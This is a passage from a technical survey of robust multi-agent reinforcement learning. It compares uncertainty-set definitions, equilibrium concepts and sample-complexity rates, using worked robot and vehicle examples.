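A softer alternative lets the adversary choose any policy for the others but penalises it for departing from the expected one. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, study agents who evaluate their payoffs with a convex risk measure, a class that includes such penalties. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, the calculation is the same as in the Kullback-Leibler backup, and action $a_i$ is worth

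$$-\lambda\log\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\,e^{-r_i(a_i,a_{-i})/\lambda}.$$

If the employer inspects half the time and $\lambda=10$, shirking is worth about 3.8 to the worker instead of 5, so the worker prefers to work. If the employer's real policy has divergence $D$ from the expected one, the worker's expected payoff from shirking is at least $3.8-10D$. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as $D$ grows, rather than staying at 3.8 across a fixed set of policies.

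Mazumdar and colleagues combine risk aversion with the error-prone choices of quantal response equilibria. They prove that the resulting equilibria can be computed in polynomial time in all finite one-shot games if the agents are sufficiently risk-averse and error-prone. The required levels do not depend on the payoffs. They extend the result to finite-horizon Markov games, where agents are averse to randomness in both the environment and the other agents' actions. The agents must not be averse to their own randomisation, because an equilibrium may not exist if they are.

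The paper also fits the model to people's average play in 13 experimental games, and the parameters needed to match that play within 1 per cent fall in the tractable range. The fit uses separate parameters for each game, so it shows that the model can reproduce human play but not that it would predict play in a new game.

These equilibria suit deployments where other agents' behaviour varies erratically around a known pattern. They protect less against a partner that switches to a new strategy, especially one that is very unlikely under the expected policy.

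### Uncertain rewards

Zhang and colleagues motivate their robust Markov game with self-driving cars that do not know one another's rewards. Each agent $i$ has a compact set $\bar{\mathcal{R}}_i(s)$ of possible reward tables for each state. With known transitions, a joint policy $\pi$ is a robust equilibrium if, at every state, each agent's policy attains the maximum in

$$V_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i'}\;\min_{R\in\bar{\mathcal{R}}_i(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}\left[R(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i(s')\right].$$

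This definition does not quite match the motivation, because the minimum is over agent $i$'s own rewards. The other agents' rewards affect agent $i$ only through their equilibrium policies.

The inspection game shows why the difference matters. Suppose the worker's payoff from shirking without an inspection could be anything from 8 to 12, and all other payoffs are certain. In the robust game, the worker plans for 8 and is indifferent when $8(1-y)=5$, so the employer inspects with probability 0.375. But if the real payoff is 12 and the worker knows it, shirking pays 7.5 on average, more than the 5 from working. The worker then always shirks, and the employer gets about −8.1. The employer would have to inspect with probability 0.58 to keep this worker indifferent, so the uncertainty set leads to too few inspections even though the employer is the one who needed protection.

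Reward uncertainty in this sense means that an agent's own reward function is wrong, for example because a designer has set the penalty for damage too low. An agent that is unsure of the other agents' goals needs a set of policies they might follow, or a probabilistic belief about their payoffs, as in Harsanyi's Bayesian games.

Zhang and colleagues test a still narrower case in their experiments. They use simulated games like those of Li and colleagues, replace each reward with a noisy one centred on the true value, and train agents with MADDPG, M3DDPG and their own robust method. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, all three methods almost always succeed without noise, but only the robust method still has a high success rate when the noise is strong.

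The results are less uniform in keep-away, where an agent tries to occupy a target that an adversary also wants. These are the average numbers of steps per episode that the agent spends on the target against an adversary trained with MADDPG:

| Noise level | Agent trained with MADDPG | Agent trained with the robust method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.76 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 10.15 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 7.21 |
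| 3 | 1.37 | 5.35 |

The robust method does twice as well at a noise level of 1 as it does without noise, so caution alone does not explain its low noise-free score. In the predator-prey game, the robust method does better even without noise. The experiments support the method as a way to learn from noisy rewards, but they do not test agents whose rewards are consistently wrong, which is what the worst-case definition describes.

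### False observations

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, give each agent an adversary that knows the true state $s$ and can show the agent any state $\tilde s$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The agent chooses its action from $\pi_i(\cdot\mid\tilde s)$, but the transitions still start from $s$. In a robust equilibrium, no agent can raise its value by changing its policy, and no adversary can lower its agent's value by changing its own, whatever the true state.

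He et al. illustrate observation uncertainty with two robots whose paths cross. One robot misreads the other's position, takes a straight path that looks safe, and crashes. A robust path avoids every position the other robot could occupy given that reading.

Such an equilibrium may not exist. With uncertain transitions, an agent knows the current state and can choose the best action for each state separately. With false observations, two states may look the same, and the agent must then use the same policy in both. Suppose the true state is A or B, and the adversary can show either one. The agent gets a reward of 1 for turning left in A or right in B, and 0 for the wrong turn. A policy can be the best response in both states only if the adversary never shows the same observation in both. The agent then gets 1 in each state, but the adversary can reduce the reward in A to 0 by showing what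 it was showing in B, so no pair of policies is stable.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that these equilibria do not always exist. They note that He and colleagues' existence result requires the adversary's policy to be a one-to-one map, which shows a different observation for each true state. If the map is fixed, the agent can decode it and the game is an ordinary Markov game. But one-to-one maps alone do not restore the equilibrium in the example with A and B, because an adversary that can choose between the truthful map and the one that swaps the two states can still reduce a payoff of 1 to 0.

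Han and colleagues propose that the agents instead maximise their worst-case value averaged over the initial states, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for this objective when the sets of states and actions are finite. In the example, if the initial state is A with probability 0.9, the solution is always to turn left, which guarantees 0.9 on average but nothing in state B. Their agents all share one reward function, so the proposal applies to teams and leaves open what agents with different interests would agree to.

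State perturbations describe sensor errors, delayed messages and attacks on either. They leave the physics and the rewards exact.

### A partner that brakes late

The same fault can fit several of these models. Suppose a robot and its partner approach a crossing. The robot can cross or yield, and the partner can brake early or late. Crossing earns the robot 0.2 immediately, and braking early costs the partner 0.1. The next stage is worth 1 to each of them, or 0 after a collision. If the robot crosses, the simulator gives a collision probability of 0.02 when the partner brakes early and 0.5 when it brakes late. If the robot yields, there is no collision. The returns, with the robot's first, are:

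| | Partner brakes early | Partner brakes late |
|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses | 1.18, 0.88 | 0.70, 0.50 |
| Robot yields | 1.00, 0.90 | 1.00, 1.00 |

In simulation the two learn the equilibrium in which the robot crosses and the partner brakes early. After deployment, the partner's braking comes late.

One explanation is a transition error, in which the partner chooses to brake early but its brakes are worn. With a joint-action total variation ball of radius $\sigma$ that excludes next states the simulator never produces, crossing is worth $1.18-\sigma$ and yielding is worth 1, so the robot yields once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.18. The partner then brakes late, since nobody is crossing. If the ball includes all next states, the value of yielding also falls by $\sigma$, and the robot crosses at every radius.

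The brakes may instead work properly while the partner sometimes chooses to brake late. With a total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the partner's policy, crossing is worth $1.18-0.48\varepsilon$, and the robot yields when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.375. If the partner applies the same radius to the robot's policy, it brakes early once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.21, even when it expects the robot to yield. Between 0.21 and 0.375, the only equilibrium is therefore the one learned in simulation. Above 0.375, the robot yields and the partner also brakes early, so both lose time even though neither intends to risk a collision.

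Third, the designer may have misjudged the partner's reward. If braking early actually lowers the partner's reward by 0.6, the partner does better by braking late whatever the robot does, and the robot should yield. With a set in the style of Zhang and colleagues around the robot's own rewards, an equal margin of error in every cell lowers the value of both its actions equally, so the robot still crosses. A margin on the 0.2 alone makes it yield once that margin exceeds 0.18, but this has nothing to do with the partner. A set around the partner's rewards can make the partner brake late, and so make the robot yield, but it describes a partner that is unsure of its own rewards.

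### When one set can cover two sources of error

When the robot crosses, the collision rate is 0.164 whether its partner decides to brake late 30 per cent of the time or has brakes that act late 30 per cent of the time. A transition ball of radius 0.144 covers either fault, so the designer does not need to know which one is present. As with the fictitious set, this works only if all the harm comes through the next state.

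Adding the limits on separate errors can make the transition radius too large. Suppose worn brakes can add up to 0.05 to the collision probability, and the partner may brake late up to 20 per cent of the time. If these errors are modelled separately, the value of crossing falls to 1.18 − 0.05 − 0.096 = 1.034, and the robot crosses. Adding the two limits gives a radius of 0.25 and a value of 0.93, so the robot yields. The right radius for crossing is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.146, because late braking changes the collision probability by only 0.48. When the robot yields, the partner's choice has no effect on collisions, so a single radius for both actions is either too large for yielding or too small for crossing.

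Separate sets are better when the other agents' actions affect immediate rewards, or when the designer has good measurements of one source of error but not another. The robust Markov game of McMahan and colleagues combines a transition set with a reward set, and *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) defines a game with separate sets for rewards, transitions, states and actions. But separate sets assume that the errors can all take their worst values at once. In the fishing game of Shi and colleagues, one unknown probability governs both the punishments and the rewards, so a single set over that probability is more accurate.

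Observation errors are the hardest to represent with a transition set, because how much they harm the agent depends on its own policy. In the example with states A and B, false readings don't affect an agent that always turns left. A transition ball lowers the value of every policy, whether or not the policy relies on the sensor, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer a policy that works without the sensor.

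## What each set costs to learn from samples

The examples so far used known transition probabilities. In practice, a learner has to estimate them, and the number of samples it needs depends on how the uncertainty set treats the other agents' actions.

Ten agents with five actions each have 50 individual actions but $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and every joint action has its own row at each stage and state. In a game with 10 stages and 100 states, sampling each row once takes almost 10 billion samples. An eleventh agent multiplies that number by five, and this exponential growth is called the curse of multiagency.

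Even in non-robust Markov games, as Wang notes, the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Learning a coarse correlated equilibrium takes fewer samples. With a generative model, the best algorithm for non-robust games needs about $SH^4\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any agent can gain by deviating. This number grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, not their product. For robust games, researchers had to find out whether planning for the worst case would make the number of samples depend on the product again.

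The rates below omit constants and logarithmic factors. In them, $A_*$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, and $D=\min\{H,1/\min_i\sigma_i\}$ bounds how much an agent's robust values can differ between states.

### Estimating every row

The most direct method is DR-NVI, short for distributionally robust Nash value iteration, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024 for joint-action sets with total variation balls. It draws the same number of samples from every row and uses the observed frequencies as an estimate of the simulator. It then applies the backward induction described earlier to the estimated rows, solving a one-shot game at each stage and state. Depending on the solver, the output is a robust Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. The method needs about

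$$\frac{SH^3D\prod_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With 10 stages, a radius of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.1, that is a million samples for each state and joint action. For ten agents with five actions each, it comes to about $10^{13}$ samples per state.

A larger radius reduces the number of samples needed because it leaves the agents less to learn. Over 100 stages, a radius of 0.1 gives $D=10$, so DR-NVI needs about a tenth of the samples that the corresponding method needs for an ordinary game. The adversary limits how much an agent's position can matter, so errors in estimating where its actions lead matter less. At a radius of 1, an agent that knows the rewards needs no samples.

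### When one sampled next state is enough

An algorithm can avoid estimating every row by letting the agents play against one another in the simulator and sampling only the joint actions they play. Each agent must then evaluate its own actions from the sampled next states. In an ordinary game, the continuation value of a single sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of the expected continuation value.

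Contamination sets preserve this property. If the sampled next state is $s'$, the agent computes

$$(1-R)\,u(s')+R\,u_{\min},$$

and the average of this number is exactly the contamination backup. It remains correct when the other agents randomise, because the backup is affine in the row, meaning linear apart from a constant.

Jiao and Li build their algorithm on this fact. At each stage, working backward, it runs many rounds. In every round, for each agent, state and own action, it draws the other agents' actions from their current policies and samples one next state. It adds the result to a running estimate of that action's value, and the agent then shifts probability towards actions with higher estimates. The final joint policy is a weighted mixture of the policies from all the rounds. Since a round samples each agent's own actions once, the cost grows with the sum of the action counts:

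$$\frac{SH^3D\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad D=\min\{H,1/R\}.$$

Jiao and Li also prove a lower bound with $A_*$ in place of the sum, so their algorithm is within a factor of $n$ of the optimum for $n$ agents. Their guarantee holds for any accuracy up to $H$.

The equivalence between contamination and discounting helps explain why this set needs so few samples, since algorithms for ordinary games already avoided sample counts that scale with the product of the players' action counts. It also explains why Jiao and Li's algorithm can learn a robust Nash equilibrium at the same rate in two-player zero-sum games, although computing one is PPAD-hard for robust zero-sum games in general. The equivalent discounted game is still zero-sum, so this hardness does not arise.

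With a total variation ball over all next states, a backup computed from one sampled next state $s'$ is biased. If the agent treats $s'$ as certain, the adversary moves $\sigma$ of the probability from $s'$ to the worst state, and the backup is $(1-\sigma)u(s')+\sigma u_{\min}$. This is the contamination formula with $R=\sigma$, so the agent would learn the contamination game instead of its own. For the earlier row with values 10, 15 and 20 and a radius of 0.2, its estimates would average 16.0 instead of the correct 15.5, and more rounds would not remove the error.

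Wang shows that no other formula based on a single next state can work for every row. The average of any such formula is linear in the row's probabilities, while the total variation backup is strictly convex between some rows.

### Guarantees for very small sets

The error from using one next state is at most $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ times the spread of the continuation values, by the same argument that bounded the gap between joint-action and fictitious sets. Both the error and the robustness are negligible when the radius is tiny.

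The earliest guarantee that avoids the product of action counts holds only for very small uncertainty sets. It comes from *Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which agents learn by playing complete episodes and each agent updates its own policy. The algorithm finds an approximate robust correlated equilibrium, which is stronger than a robust CCE, in about $SA_*^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The sets' diameter must be at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, which is 0.00001 for 100 states, 10 stages and an accuracy of 0.1.

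If the diameter is a total variation distance, the bound $\delta H(H-1)/2$ given at the start implies that the value of a joint policy varies by at most $\varepsilon/(2S)$ within such a set. Even if the diameter only limits the change in each probability, the value varies by at most $\varepsilon/4$. In either case, an ordinary correlated equilibrium with accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ is also a robust one with accuracy $\varepsilon$, so the agents could ignore the uncertainty set.

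Ma and colleagues also allow diameters up to $p_{\min}/H$, but this requires $1/p_{\min}^2$ times as many episodes. Wang describes $p_{\min}$ as a lower bound on the probability of visiting each state. In a game with 100 states and 10 stages, $p_{\min}$ is therefore at most 1/100, so the diameter is at most 0.001 and the number of episodes is multiplied by at least 10,000. Wang adds that both guarantees assume an accurate estimator of the robust backup.

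### Batches for the fictitious set

Shi and colleagues developed the algorithm Robust-Q-FTRL for fictitious sets with total variation balls of any positive radius. It resembles the algorithm of Jiao and Li, but in every round it draws $N$ next states, instead of one, for each agent, state and action of that agent. For each draw, the other agents sample their actions from their current policies, so the observed frequencies of the next states approximate the averaged row at the centre of the fictitious set. The agent then applies the total variation backup to these frequencies.

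A batch of order $H^2D/\varepsilon^2$ keeps the error of the backup small enough, and each stage takes about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Over $H$ stages, $S$ states and all the agents' own actions, the total is

$$\frac{SH^6D\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

The batches are why $\varepsilon$ appears to the fourth power. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many rounds, and each batch must also be four times as large.

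In 2024 Shi and colleagues described Robust-Q-FTRL as the first algorithm to break the curse of multiagency in robust Markov games under any definition of the uncertainty set. They credited both the new fictitious set and adaptive sampling, in which the current policies determine which joint actions the algorithm samples. They compared it only with DR-NVI, which uses the standard set and samples every row, so they did not separate the effects of the two changes. Jiao and Li then avoided the curse with a joint-action set, but only by switching from total variation to contamination. Wang has since avoided it for the standard set with total variation balls of any radius. Adaptive sampling is therefore enough to avoid the curse without the fictitious set.

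### Wang's algorithm for the standard set

Wang's algorithm learns a robust CCE as follows:

1. At the last stage, no transition follows and the rewards are known. The algorithm computes an exact CCE for each state without taking any samples.
2. It moves back one stage. The later continuation values are now fixed, so the agents face a one-shot game at each state, with payoffs that depend on unknown rows.
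3. The agents play this game for many rounds. In each round, every agent draws an action from its current mixed strategy, and the algorithm samples a batch of next states from the row of the resulting joint action.
4. Each agent applies the total variation backup to the batch, using its own continuation values and radius, and adds its immediate reward.
5. Each agent uses this payoff to adjust the probability of the action it has just played.
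6. After the last round, the algorithm stores the agents' strategies from all the rounds as the joint policy for that state, and each agent's average payoff as its continuation value. It then returns to step 2 until it reaches the first stage.

Wang's algorithm fixes the other agents' actions for a whole batch of samples, whereas Robust-Q-FTRL redraws them for every sample. In the earlier example, vehicle 2 turns left or right with equal probability and the radius is 0.1. Robust-Q-FTRL's backup is then close to the fictitious set's value of 0.4. The backup in Wang's algorithm is 0.9 in some rounds and 0 in others, which averages to the joint-action set's value of 0.45.

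All agents can use the same batch of samples. Suppose vehicle 1 goes and vehicle 2 waits at the junction, and 6 of 20 sampled next states are blocked, so the estimated chance of a clear junction is 0.7. If vehicle 1 has a radius of 0.1, its worst-case chance of a clear junction is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and its payoff is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. If vehicle 2 has a radius of 0.2, its payoff is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. An unlucky batch skews both vehicles' estimates at once, but the guarantee still holds. Given the past, each agent chooses its action independently of the other agents' choices and of the sampling noise, so Wang can bound each agent's regret separately.

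The agents learn from bandit feedback, which means that an agent observes a payoff only for the action it played. It converts this payoff into a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight of the played action $b$ by

$$w_i(b)\leftarrow w_i(b)\exp\left\{-\gamma_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{x_i(b)+\gamma_i}\right\},$$

where $x_i(b)$ was the probability of playing $b$ and $\gamma_i$ is a small constant. The next strategy is proportional to the weights. Dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that the agent tries some actions less often than others. Without the added $\gamma_i$, a loss of 0.5 on an action with probability 0.01 would count as 50, and with $\gamma_i=0.01$ it counts as 25. The constant makes the estimates slightly too low but much less volatile.

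Because all the agents learn from the same rounds, the number of rounds needed depends on the largest number of actions any one agent has, not on the number of combinations of all the agents' actions. The number of agents affects it only through a logarithm.

The batch size does not depend on the number of states either. By the tail formula, the total variation backup depends only on the probabilities that the continuation value exceeds each threshold. A batch of $n$ samples estimates each of these probabilities with a mean absolute error of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Adding up over the thresholds bounds the bias of the backup:

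$$\left|\mathbb{E}\,T_\sigma(\hat p_n,u)-T_\sigma(p,u)\right|\le\frac{\mathrm{sp}(u)}{2\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat p_n$ contains the observed frequencies. Estimating the whole row in total variation distance would take more samples as the number of states grew.

Because the backup is convex, the bias can only be upward, so the agent is on average too optimistic about its worst case. Suppose two equally likely next states have values 0 and 1, and the radius is 0.5. The correct backup is 0, but the estimate averages 0.25 with one sample, about 0.02 with 100 and about 0.002 with 10,000.

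Errors also add up over the stages, so Wang requires an accuracy of $\varepsilon/(2H)$ at each one. This takes about $A_*D^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds per stage and state, with about $D^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples per round. Multiplying these by $S$ states and $H$ stages gives

$$\frac{SA_*H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

If all the radii are zero, one sample per round is enough and the rate falls to $SA_*H^5/\varepsilon^2$. The batches are therefore needed only because the backup is nonlinear, at least in this analysis.

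Even without the product, the algorithm is impractical. For ten agents with five actions each, 100 states, 10 stages, a radius of 0.1, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, Wang's theorem requires about 34 billion rounds at each state in the first stage, with 1.5 million samples per round. The stored strategies for one such state would contain about 1.7 trillion numbers, while a table of all the joint actions has fewer than 10 million entries. These counts cover the worst case, and an implementation might do well with far fewer rounds, but Wang reports no experiments.

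### Comparing the rates

| Set and source | Equilibrium | Access to samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-action, total variation: Shi and colleagues | Robust Nash, correlated or CCE | Generative model, every row equally often | $SH^3D\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Joint-action, diameter at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$: Ma and colleagues | Robust correlated | Episodes of play | $SA_*^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
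| Fictitious, total variation: Shi and colleagues | Robust CCE over product policies | Generative model, adaptive | $SH^6D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Joint-action, contamination: Jiao and Li | Robust CCE | Generative model, adaptive | $SH^3D\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Joint-action, total variation: Wang | Robust CCE | Generative model, adaptive | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ |

DR-NVI and Wang's algorithm can solve the same problem, so their rates are comparable. Wang's is lower when

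$$\frac{\prod_iA_i}{A_*}>\frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $H=10$, $D=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the right-hand side is 10 million. If each agent has five actions, the left-hand side is about 9.8 million for 11 agents and 48.8 million for 12, so Wang's algorithm needs fewer samples than DR-NVI when there are 12 or more agents. With 12 agents, it needs about $5\times10^{13}$ samples per state, against $2.4\times10^{14}$ for DR-NVI. Relaxing $\varepsilon$ to 1, a tenth of the maximum return, lowers the crossover to nine agents.

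These comparisons ignore constants, which could change the results. Wang's bound has an explicit constant of 8,224, while Shi and colleagues do not specify theirs. If their constant were 1 and the logarithmic terms in the two bounds were equal, the crossover would move from 12 agents to 17.

Shi and colleagues also prove that, for the standard set, any method using fewer than about $SH^3DA_*/\varepsilon^2$ samples fails with probability at least 1/8 on some game. The theorem requires at least 12 stages, radii bounded away from 1 and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. The sample count for DR-NVI exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $\prod_iA_i/A_*$, and the count for Wang's algorithm exceeds it by a factor of $H^2D^3/\varepsilon^2$, so the crossover is where these two factors are equal.

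The bound leaves open how much either method could improve. It holds even when only one agent has a choice to make, so it does not measure how much other agents add to the number of samples needed. It also covers learners that fix their sampling plan in advance, as DR-NVI does, but Wang's algorithm chooses rows in response to earlier samples, so a sharp comparison would need a lower bound for adaptive sampling, as Wang points out.

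Rates for different sets are harder to compare, because they count samples for solving different games. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their rate for fictitious sets is not directly comparable with earlier ones. With ten agents, five actions each, 10 stages and a radius of 0.1, the fictitious rate is a tenth of Wang's. But the two sets give different worst-case values at the same radius. In the delivery-robot example, a joint-action set needs a radius of about 0.53 to match the worst-case value of a fictitious set with a radius of 0.1. With those two radii, $D$ for the joint-action set falls to about 1.9, and the fictitious rate is about 80 times Wang's. Both rates are upper bounds, so better algorithms could change this comparison.

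For Kullback-Leibler balls, the number of samples needed can also depend on very rare transitions. If a failure has a nominal probability of one in a million, a learner that draws 100,000 samples from the row has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. It would then estimate the worst-case probability as zero, although the correct value at a radius of 0.2 is 0.022. With a total variation ball over all next states, missing the failure makes almost no difference. Wang's bound on the bias relies on the tail formula for total variation, and extending it to Kullback-Leibler or chi-square balls is an open problem. For single agents, Wang cites earlier work showing that total variation sets never make learning harder than in the ordinary problem, while chi-square sets can make it considerably harder.

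### Learning by interaction

A generative model lets a learner sample any state on request. Farhat and colleagues point out that in areas such as autonomous systems and healthcare, a good simulator or a comprehensive dataset may not exist. They study agents that learn by playing episodes in the nominal environment and observe only the states they reach. They measure success by robust regret, the sum over episodes of the most that any agent could gain in worst-case return by deviating from the policy played. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, the average gain from deviating goes to zero.

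Total variation balls over all next states can make this impossible. Suppose a vehicle drives for three stages and earns 1 per stage on the road and nothing in a ditch. In the nominal environment, it never leaves the road. If it is in the ditch, steering one way returns it to the road at the next stage and steering the other way keeps it in the ditch, but the learner does not know which way works.

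With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can put the vehicle in the ditch with probability 0.1. The vehicle's robust value is 2.80 if it would then steer the correct way and 2.71 otherwise. The learner never sees the ditch in training, so it cannot distinguish an environment where left works from one where right works. Whatever policy it chooses, it loses an average of at least 0.045 per episode in at least one of the two environments, however long it trains. With a generative model, it could sample the two rows for the ditch directly.

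Farhat and colleagues construct a harder instance of the same kind, in which every algorithm has regret of order $K\min\{H,\prod_iA_i\}$. An algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear regret with these balls only if games like this one are excluded.

One way to exclude them is to assume that the worst state has a value of zero whatever the agents do there. The learner then knows that state's value without visiting it. Wang credits this condition to 2024 work by Lu and co-authors on single agents, and Zheng and Lin use a version of it for games with shared features. In the example, the assumption means that the vehicle can never leave the ditch, and its robust value is 2.71.

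Another assumption, used by Ghosh and colleagues, restricts the ball to next states that the nominal environment can produce. The adversary can then no longer send the vehicle into the ditch, and the robust value rises to 3. Under both assumptions, the agents don't need to learn what to do in the ditch, because under the first nothing helps and under the second the vehicle never gets there. As a result, they don't learn to recover from a situation that training never produced.

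Rare states are still a problem for the restricted ball. If the vehicle enters the ditch once in a million episodes, the ball lets the adversary raise that probability to about 0.1. The learner waits about a million episodes for its first visit, and its regret may reach about 45,000 in that time. A useful regret bound for this set must therefore depend on how rarely such states occur in the environment, or assume that they occur often enough.

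After each episode, Farhat and colleagues' algorithm, MORNAVI, estimates the nominal environment from all the episodes so far. For each joint action, it computes a robust value and adds a bonus based on how uncertain the estimate is. It plans with these optimistic values, which encourages the agents to try joint actions they have rarely tried. The bonus accounts for uncertainty about the nominal environment, while the robust value still accounts for worst-case departures from that environment.

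Regret bounds have been proved for total variation and Kullback-Leibler sets. According to Wang, these bounds scale with the product of the players' action counts for robust Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

They also prove a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{K\prod_iA_i}$ that holds even when the adversary cannot use unseen states. For ten agents with five actions each, ignoring constants, bringing the average regret down to 0.1 would take almost a billion episodes. But this bound is for robust Nash equilibria, where Wang notes that exponential growth is expected even in ordinary games. It leaves open whether agents could learn a robust CCE by interaction without the number of episodes growing with the product of their action counts. Ma and colleagues achieve this only under their restrictive conditions, and Wang leaves extending his shared batches to interaction for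 future work.

### Many states

Every rate in the table grows with the number of states, so these bounds can't be used for problems with continuous positions or camera images. Bounds can instead depend on the number of features. The dual formula for total variation shows why this works even though the backup is nonlinear. For any fixed cap on the continuation values, the expected capped value is linear in the row. If the row is linear in $d$ known features, so is this expectation, and a learner can fit it with $d$ coefficients. The learner then chooses the cap that gives the highest result.

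Zheng and Lin's regret bound depends on $d$ instead of the number of states. Gai and Shi combine features with fictitious sets. Their features describe only the state and the agent's own action, so the learner does not need separate estimates for each joint action. But the averaged rows change whenever the other agents change their policies, so samples from an earlier round may not reflect the set's current centre.

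Ghosh and colleagues also study agents that learn by interaction, but allow general classes of functions rather than only linear features. With their restricted ball, the learner does not have to estimate values in states it can never visit.

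## Fitting the set to a measured gap, and evidence from tests

The samples counted in the previous section come from the nominal environment. More of them improve the estimate of the simulator's rows but do not show how far those rows are from the real ones. To choose a radius that makes the robust value a guarantee about deployment, a designer needs deployment data or a reliable bound on the simulator's errors.

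### Estimating the radius from deployment data

Suppose a designer observes $n$ real transitions from one row. Let $p^0$ be the simulator's row, $p$ the real one and $\hat p$ the observed frequencies. By the triangle inequality,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p^0,p)\le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p^0,\hat p)+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat p,p).$$

The designer can compute the distance between $p^0$ and $\hat p$, and needs a bound on the distance between $\hat p$ and $p$. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of states. For one group, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\eta^2}$. With $S$ states there are $2^S-2$ groups that are neither empty nor complete. Adding up their probabilities of error shows that, with confidence $1-\delta$,

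$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat p,p)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((2^S-2)/\delta\big)}{2n}} .$$

For 10 states, 1,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 0.070. If the observed frequencies lie 0.05 from the simulator's row, a radius of 0.12 is enough for that row.

A joint-action set has many more rows. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so a game with 10 states has 10,240 rows, even if the transition probabilities are the same at every stage. For all the bounds to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, the designer divides the 5 per cent chance of error among the rows. With 1,000 samples per row, the margin rises only slightly, to 0.098, but the samples total 10.24 million deployment transitions. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 980 million transitions.

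The estimate also tends to be too large. If 10 next states are equally likely, the frequencies in 1,000 samples lie about 0.038 from the true row on average. Even a perfect simulator would therefore get an average radius of about 0.108 for a single row. A designer with that much data could instead centre the set on the observed frequencies and use a radius of 0.070. Adding the estimated distance makes sense mainly when the set must stay centred on the simulator, for example because the agents train in it.

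The margin added for sampling error can change the equilibrium by itself. In the simulated junction, a blockage has probability 0.25 when one vehicle goes alone. If 1,000 real crossings produce 270 blockages, the gap from the simulator is 0.02. With only two outcomes the margin is 0.043, so the radius is 0.063. With a ball that excludes next states the simulator never produces, going alone is worth 0.987, and both vehicles wait. If 10,000 crossings produce 2,700 blockages, which is the same rate, the radius falls to 0.034, going alone is worth 1.016, and one vehicle can again go while the other waits.

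This method cannot set the radius of a Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball if the deployment data contain a next state to which the simulator gives zero probability, because no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that allows that state. Such a state may still be possible even if it doesn't appear in the data. For example, after 1,000 transitions without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.003 at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 transitions.

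### Checking one joint policy instead of the whole set

A designer who has already chosen a joint policy needs less data. Under a deterministic joint policy, the agents use one row per state, so 10 rows determine their returns. With 1,000 samples per row (10,000 in total), the margin is 0.078. To bound what an agent could gain by deviating, the designer also needs the rows that any single agent could reach by changing its action. There are then 16 joint actions per state in total, or 160 rows, and 160,000 samples are needed for a margin of 0.087.

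This saving depends on keeping the policy, because if the agents recompute their equilibrium with the measured radius, they may choose joint actions for which the designer has no data.

The fictitious set has one averaged row for each combination of state, agent and own action, or 200 rows in this game. Each transition provides one sample for each of the five agents, so about 40,000 transitions would give each averaged row 1,000 samples if every agent used its actions equally often. Again, the estimates apply only to that joint policy.

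Measuring returns directly takes even less data and needs no uncertainty set. If an episode has 10 stages and a return between 0 and 10, then 1,000 deployment episodes (10,000 transitions) give a 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the mean return that is only 0.39 below the observed average. However, the policy must run in the real system before anyone knows whether it is safe, and the bound applies only to the conditions in which the episodes took place.

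### Radii from judgement and tuning

Most experiments use no deployment data, so researchers choose the radius by judgement or by testing several values on perturbed simulators. Zheng and Lin treat the radius as each player's risk preference, with a smaller radius for players more willing to take risks. This is a coherent way to choose an objective, but it provides no evidence that the real environment lies in the set.

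The size of the set can also depend on a training parameter that can't be directly interpreted as a distance. In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, a neural network acts as nature and chooses harmful rewards, while a penalty keeps these close to the rewards the agents observe. They report that penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01 were too small to keep nature inside the intended set. Weights between 0.1 and 1 generally worked, but the best value depended on the task.

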